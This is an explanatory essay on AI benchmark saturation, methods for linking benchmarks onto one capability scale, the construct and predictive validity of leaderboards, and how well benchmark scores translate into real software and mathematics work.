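| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

The test changed during this period. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 the operators let models use ten times as many tokens, and reran only some of the earlier models. In June 2026 they found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that they corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, which is why the last row has a smaller total. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

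The repairs can explain only part of the last rise of almost 60 points. Even if GPT-5.4 Pro had kept all 18 of its solutions and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored 30 of 41, or 73%. At least 24 points of the rise must therefore have another cause, most likely a better model.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. This access doesn't seem to explain the record. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of those it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, so it solved at least 19 of the 20 that OpenAI did not have access to.

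The case also shows how quickly an apparent limit can disappear. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined many runs on the easier tiers. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. More attempts with the same models would have solved few additional problems, but within a year a new model solved nearly all the problems in the harder tier.

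Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions in many fields, rose similarly. The best score was 8% in early 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer score is for a model with tools, so the rise reflects both better models and the use of tools. In log-odds, the scale on which steady progress makes a straight line, the exam's record rose by 3.5 and Tier 4's by 6.4. The Tier 4 figure is very uncertain, because one more mistake would have lowered it to 5.7.

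### Starting again with a harder test

When a benchmark is saturated, its successor starts a new record near zero. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has $300 and 72 hours for each problem and must produce a proof or disproof that the program Lean can check. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other models scored 0%. If this record were joined to Tier 4's, GPT-6 Astra's score would appear to fall from 97.6% to 3%.

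When models score near zero on a new test, it separates them as poorly as a saturated test, on which they score near the maximum. A model that could solve 4% of such problems would score zero about one time in 16. The four zeros therefore don't show that those models are equally good, and Astra's two solutions in a single run are weak evidence that it is better. But Astra solved the same two problems in every further attempt, so those solutions were not luck. With larger budgets it also solved three others, which don't count towards its score.

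The new test also requires a different skill, rewriting a proof in Lean, which can be a huge job. An 18-page proof of another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines. A model may find a solution but use up its budget before it finishes the code. Replacing a benchmark therefore changes what the record measures as well as how hard the test is.

### Linking tests through shared models

Some models have taken both the old test and the new one, and their scores can connect the two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this overlap to place models and benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

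$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where *C*ₘ is the model's capability, *D*ᵦ the benchmark's difficulty, and *α*ᵦ how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose that both tests have a slope of 1, and that model A took only the old test, model C only the new one, and model B both:

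1. On the old test A scores 50% and B scores 88%. This puts B two units above A.
2. B scores 12% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty is two units above B.
3. C scores 50% on the new test, so C is level with its difficulty, and four units above A.

A and C never took the same test, so the comparison between them depends entirely on B. If B's developers had trained it specially for the old test, B would seem further above A than it really is, and so would C.

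Real data has many such links. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. Many solutions fit equally well, because the predicted scores stay the same if you add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

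The slope, *α*, determines how long a benchmark lasts. Raising a score from 10% to 90% takes a gain of 4.4/*α* units of capability. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so their scores would cover that range in two years on a benchmark with a slope of 4, and in one year on a benchmark with a slope of 8. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which would correspond to slopes between about 3 and 8. A test lasts longer if it mixes easy and very hard questions, but then fewer of its questions distinguish between models from the same year.

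### The trend and what could distort it

The yearly gain of 0.55 units (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) is about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To make the units easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared them with how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete. On that conversion, a gain of 0.55 units corresponds to completing tasks that take people 7.6 times as long, which means that task length doubles about every four months.

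They also used the scale to separate the effect of better methods from that of greater computing power. They estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The estimate relies on three families of Llama models, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction a year.

Progress seems to have sped up in 2024. The slope of the best-fitting line rises in April of that year from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase is just short of the study's threshold of 2 for an acceleration. But in simulations with steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The separate measure of task length also suggests a speed-up in 2024, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

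Test preparation remains a possible explanation, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models from late 2023 on had extra practice. If that practice raised scores on many benchmarks at once, the method would count the gain as capability. Linking benchmarks removes the problem of ceilings, but the scale is still affected by contamination, faulty questions and differences in test conditions.

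Other weaknesses come from the model itself:

- Its curve runs from 0% to 100%, although guessing gives 25% on many multiple-choice tests and errors can keep the maximum below 100%.
- It probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.
- Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers stayed the same.
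- The straight trend depends on the chosen shape of the curve. Stretching the upper end of the capability scale and bending the curve to match would fit the scores just as well, but progress would then appear to accelerate.

Describing a model with one number is the largest simplification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted, and several Claude models scored lower.

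### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI keeps a version of this scale up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it now calculates from 41 benchmarks. The current method draws on item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams, and uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the uncertainty of each value. Readers can convert an index value into the model's expected score on each benchmark, which is easier to interpret.

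The index gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at medium effort, 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* put GPT-6 Astra first with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Astra's 16-point lead over GPT-5 was four fifths of GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That comparison would not be possible with old benchmark percentages or the 3% on the Erdős problems.

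Separate indices for mathematics and software show some of what a single number hides. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software, below Fable 5.1's 167.

Values from different versions of the scale are comparable only if enough models link the versions. Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch AI's index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It uses the same method as the public index, but few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so values from the two versions can't be compared.

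## From a higher rank to a real gain in capability

Even if an index shows that one model is more capable than another, a company choosing between them still has to judge which would do its own work better. Suppose model A repairs 60% of the faults in a software benchmark and model B repairs 50%. A reader could draw three conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

| Conclusion | What it needs |
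|---|---|
| A did better on this test | Equal test conditions, no leaked answers, and a lead larger than chance variation |
| A is better at programming | Tasks that represent programming, and a score that depends on little else |
| A is more useful to a software team | Work in which programming is the bottleneck, and a gain worth more than A's extra cost or delay |

The second conclusion depends on construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The third depends on predictive validity, or how well scores forecast results outside the test. A test can have one without the other. For example, a flawless test of arithmetic would do little to predict a bookkeeping firm's delays if most of them came from missing receipts.

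### Testing what a benchmark measures

Psychologists test a new anxiety questionnaire by checking whether people's scores on it agree closely with their scores on existing anxiety tests, and less closely with their scores on tests of something else. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one claims to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and calculated how similarly each pair ranked the models. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had problems with answer formats.

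One of their targets was BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong: John, Maria or "not answerable". The last option is correct. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. To see which weakness matters more, Desai and colleagues calculated

$$D = \overline{|\rho(\text{BBQ}, \text{reasoning tests})|} - \overline{|\rho(\text{BBQ}, \text{other bias tests})|}$$

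where *ρ* is the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, and the bars mean averages. The result was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy ranks models more like a reasoning test than like a bias test. Developers often report no other bias benchmark for a new model. A test of whether models refuse harmless requests, OR-Bench, passed the same check easily.

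The comparison group for BBQ was weak, though, because bias benchmarks often disagree. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the disagreement may come from different ideas of bias rather than bad tests.

Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with each other. The researchers also predicted whether models would answer individual questions correctly, using either one hidden ability per model or a separate one for each benchmark. They measured accuracy as the chance that a prediction ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. Using separate abilities improved this by only 0.011 when a reasoning test was paired with a knowledge test, compared with 0.062 for tests of refusing too little and refusing too much. A lead on a "reasoning" leaderboard is therefore hard to tell apart from a lead in knowledge. But the analysis didn't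 remove the effect of general ability, which raises scores on every test and may hide real differences between the two.

Benchmarks that used a language model as judge tended to rank models similarly, and this shared grading method predicted agreement better than testing the same concept did.

### What 445 benchmark papers reported

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of construct validity in papers that introduce benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 that presented a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

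| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it tested | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Contested concepts, such as harmlessness, accounted for 47.8% of the definitions, which leaves only about 41% of papers with a widely accepted definition of what they tested.

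Borrowed questions can also distort what a test measures. The problems in AIME, an American school mathematics contest, use numbers that pupils can handle without a calculator. A model's score on them may not predict its performance with larger numbers, which Bean and colleagues say are difficult for language models.

The review's percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers independently, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as one that every developer reports. A benchmark may also be valid even if its makers never checked that it was.

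### The museum of everything

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made a more basic objection in their 2021 paper *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, arguing that no dataset can measure general ability. The title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has rooms such as a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

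Raji and colleagues find the same arbitrariness in ImageNet and GLUE, which many researchers treated as tests of general vision and general language understanding. GLUE's makers chose its tasks from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues, and rejected some for practical reasons such as licensing. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about 1% from China. Raji and colleagues argue that adding more tasks would not solve the problem.

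They accept that benchmarks are useful, and want them to return to the role they had in early speech recognition and translation, where each test stood for a definite practical task. For broader abilities they recommend other methods, such as test sets that systematically cover known skills, error analysis, and separate results for different groups of people.

A finite test can represent a much larger set of tasks if its items are a fair sample, as an opinion poll can represent a country. A pollster knows which population to sample, but nobody has listed the tasks that make up "language understanding", so nobody can tell whether GLUE sampled them fairly. The objection that a finite test can't measure a general ability is therefore strongest for language understanding.

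### Agreement between benchmarks

The correlations that make reasoning hard to separate from knowledge also support leaderboards. If tests with different questions rank models in much the same order, an arbitrary choice of tasks does less harm than the museum comparison suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, benchmarks agreed more after every model had equal practice, which supports the same conclusion.

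A strong correlation can still leave the top places unreliable. The open models in the study by Desai and colleagues ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and almost any test will separate the largest from the smallest. The leading models are much closer. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the company behind the coding agent Devin compares seven models on two versions of Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line tasks:

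| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5% | 7.6% |

The rank correlation between the columns is 0.71, which many researchers would call strong. Yet SWE-2 ranks first on the older version and fourth on the newer one, with less than half of Astra's score. Its three-point lead over Astra on the older version meant little because that version was nearly saturated. A buyer who relied on that lead would have missed Astra's 31-point advantage on harder tasks of the same general kind.

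Agreement can be weaker still between agent benchmarks of different kinds. Patel and colleagues cite a study of six such benchmarks in which rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

### Open problems as outside evidence

Models have also solved problems that are not part of any benchmark. On 6 November 2026, Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system found the proof using a non-public Anthropic model, and that the whole proof exists in a form the program Lean can check.

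The conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. If the value varies appreciably, at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on it:

$$\max_i \text{Inf}_i(p) \ge \frac{1}{\text{poly}(d)}$$

Here *d* is the degree of the polynomial *p*, and poly(*d*) is some fixed power of *d*, so the bound doesn't shrink as the number of variables grows. So on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, adds that most experts hadn't expected such speed-ups, and that the result doesn't change how anyone builds quantum computers.

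More followed within weeks. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes AI proofs that the Riemann hypothesis is true, that VP ≠ VNP (an algebraic relative of P versus NP), and that the optimal exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4.

These problems had no known answers for a model to memorise, and nobody had designed them to suit a scoring program. So the rapid rise in FrontierMath scores was a sign of real mathematical ability.

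These proofs are less useful for comparing models. The model that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture has no public leaderboard entry, and a list of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed FrontierMath's hardest tier but solved very few of the open Erdős problems. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to benchmarks because a correct proof is the finished product, whereas a software repair that passes its tests still has to fit into a program that other people maintain.

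### From passing tests to merged code

The evaluation organisation METR (2026) checked how well passing SWE-bench Verified predicts whether maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, would accept a change. The Decoder reports that four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to fix the problem, according to a summary on daily.dev. The maintainers also reviewed changes written by people, which let METR adjust for inconsistency in their verdicts, and the share of passing AI-written changes they would have rejected remained roughly half.

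This directly tests predictive validity, but mainly for the level of the scores. If maintainers accepted half of each agent's successful repairs, model A's 60% would become 30% and B's 50% would become 25%, so A would still be ahead. The ranking would be wrong only if maintainers rejected a larger share of some agents' work than of others'. METR also found signs that acceptance was improving more slowly than benchmark scores, which would mean the scores overstate progress, but it considers this evidence weaker.

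METR doesn't interpret the result as a fixed limit on ability, because the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after a review. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the proportion may be quite different for current models.

Programmers write automated tests to check one particular change, so the tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI found on SWE-bench Verified. A test-based score can therefore be too low as well as too high.

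### FrontierCode

Cognition designed the FrontierCode benchmark to apply maintainers' standards. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task in the first version and wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria cover blockers, which are faults that would stop maintainers from merging a change. A change with any blocker scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted share of the points. Programs check the code's behaviour, the size of the change, and whether the agent's own tests fail on the unrepaired program, as they should. A language model judges qualities such as readability.

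In one task, the agent had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through it and printed the other lines directly. Users would see the same text, so this would pass an ordinary test. The maintainer had classed this as a blocker, because a later change to the function could send the first line somewhere else.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and leaves more for the agent to infer. If a request mentions a fault in one place and the same fault exists in another, for example, the agent should fix both. These are five of the eight models with published scores on both versions:

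| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third place to sixth among the eight. Cognition built it by training Kimi K3 further, and its lead over Kimi is 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. Since the benefit of the extra training carried over in full, the drop probably came from Kimi's weakness on harder tasks rather than from tuning SWE-2 to the old version.

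FrontierCode is closer to real work than a test suite is, but maintainers don't review each submission, so the score is still a prediction of their verdict. The benchmark may also be stricter than maintainers are. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks found flaws in the originals. Cognition also competes on the leaderboard it runs, though a new version moved Cognition's own model down three places, which is some reassurance.

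### More code, fewer releases

Even code that a maintainer would merge may not lead to a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI now use it privately. These are the estimated effects of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work independently:

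| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposed changes) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, since people still review changes and decide what to release. Their model combines the output of one stage, *X*, with human effort at the next, *H*. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If both inputs have equal weight, the formula is

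$$Y = \left( \tfrac{1}{2} X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2} H^{-3} \right)^{-1/3}$$

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

The study contains no benchmark scores, so it can't show whether a higher-ranked model helps developers more than a lower-ranked one. The small rise in releases also doesn't mean that coding benchmarks are invalid, because even a perfect measure of programming ability would predict only a small gain in releases if reviewing takes up most of the time. The effects followed the timing of major model launches, which is weak evidence that better models help at work, though the tools were also changing.

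In four app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps in the three months after release didn't increase. The apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. The study also excludes software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have had a different effect.

### What a user gains from a higher rank

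Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, describe the gap between rank and usefulness in economic terms. They treat a leaderboard as a customer that cares only about a model's rank. On one of their hypothetical leaderboards, an old statistical method scores 78%, a small neural network 81% and a large modern model 92%. Many users would welcome a lightweight model that scores 85%, but it would only rank second, so developers have little incentive to build it. Users benefit from any rise in accuracy, even one that changes no ranks, and they also care about cost, speed, fairness, and how well the model handles unfamiliar or misleading input.

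A simple calculation shows how two users can reasonably choose different models. If a correct answer is worth *v* dollars and each request costs *c*, the average benefit per request is

$$U = v \times \text{accuracy} - c$$

Suppose the 92% model costs $0.50 per request and the 85% model costs $0.05. For a user who gains $1 from each correct answer, the cheaper model is worth an average of $0.80 per request after costs, and the leader $0.42. At $10 per correct answer, the leader is worth $8.70 and the cheaper model $8.45. The two models are worth the same when a correct answer is worth about $6.43.

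Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that leaderboards require developers to report such costs and let each user decide how to weight them. They concede that developers were building efficient models anyway because customers wanted them. Several current leaderboards do show costs, but fairness and reliability are harder to reduce to a score. Work by Desai and colleagues on BBQ suggests that a score labeled "bias" may measure something else.

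### Ranking agents by how well their results carry over

In June 2026, Patel and colleagues proposed to rank agents by predictive validity instead of their average score on a benchmark. They work with AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, and suggest testing each agent in three further ways:

- on tasks held back from the same benchmark;
- on a different type of equipment, such as pumps after chillers;
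- on reworded tasks, with renamed machines or irrelevant details.

Their evidence shows why such checks are worth making. On a related benchmark, agents passed 84.1% of tasks about bearings but only 42.7% of those about motors. In a competition with 149 teams, the rank correlation between public and hidden results was 0.69 for 20 planning entries but −0.13 for 13 entries in carrying out tasks (95% interval about −0.64 to 0.45).

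The proposed score for an agent *c* is

$$PV(c) = \alpha \bar{Y}_c - \beta \sigma_c - \gamma \, IQR_c$$

The first term rewards a high average. The second penalises an agent whose rank varies between the three further tests, and the third penalises uneven results across tasks, measured by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Patel and colleagues still need to work out the weights and the form of the equation.

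The last term gives odd results when agents only pass or fail each task. An agent that passes 74% of tasks has percentiles of 0 and 1 and gets the full penalty, while one that passes 20% has 0 for both and gets none. If *α* is 1, any *γ* above 0.54 could put the worse agent ahead. The second term counts places in the table, so adding other agents could change it. This term also uses results from the further tests, and the plan is to choose weights that make the score predict the rankings on two of those same tests, so a fair trial would need new tasks.

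Patel and colleagues say what would count against their position, which is unusual and welcome. One condition is that the ordinary ranking must correlate below 0.85 with the rankings on at least two of the three further tests. Chance alone could satisfy it, however. Noise reduces an observed correlation to

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are how well each ranking would correlate with a repeat of itself. If both are 0.7, an ordering that carries over perfectly would still show a correlation of only 0.7. The researchers would have to repeat the original test to find out how much disagreement is due to noise.

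All three checks also rely only on the benchmark. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data from real plants on how often operators override an agent, how many incidents it prevents or how many false alarms it raises. Their score could usefully show that an agent copes with new test questions, but predicting results at work requires a record of those results. A plant operator could start such a record by giving several agents the same live problems, without acting on their advice, and comparing their answers with what the engineers later find.
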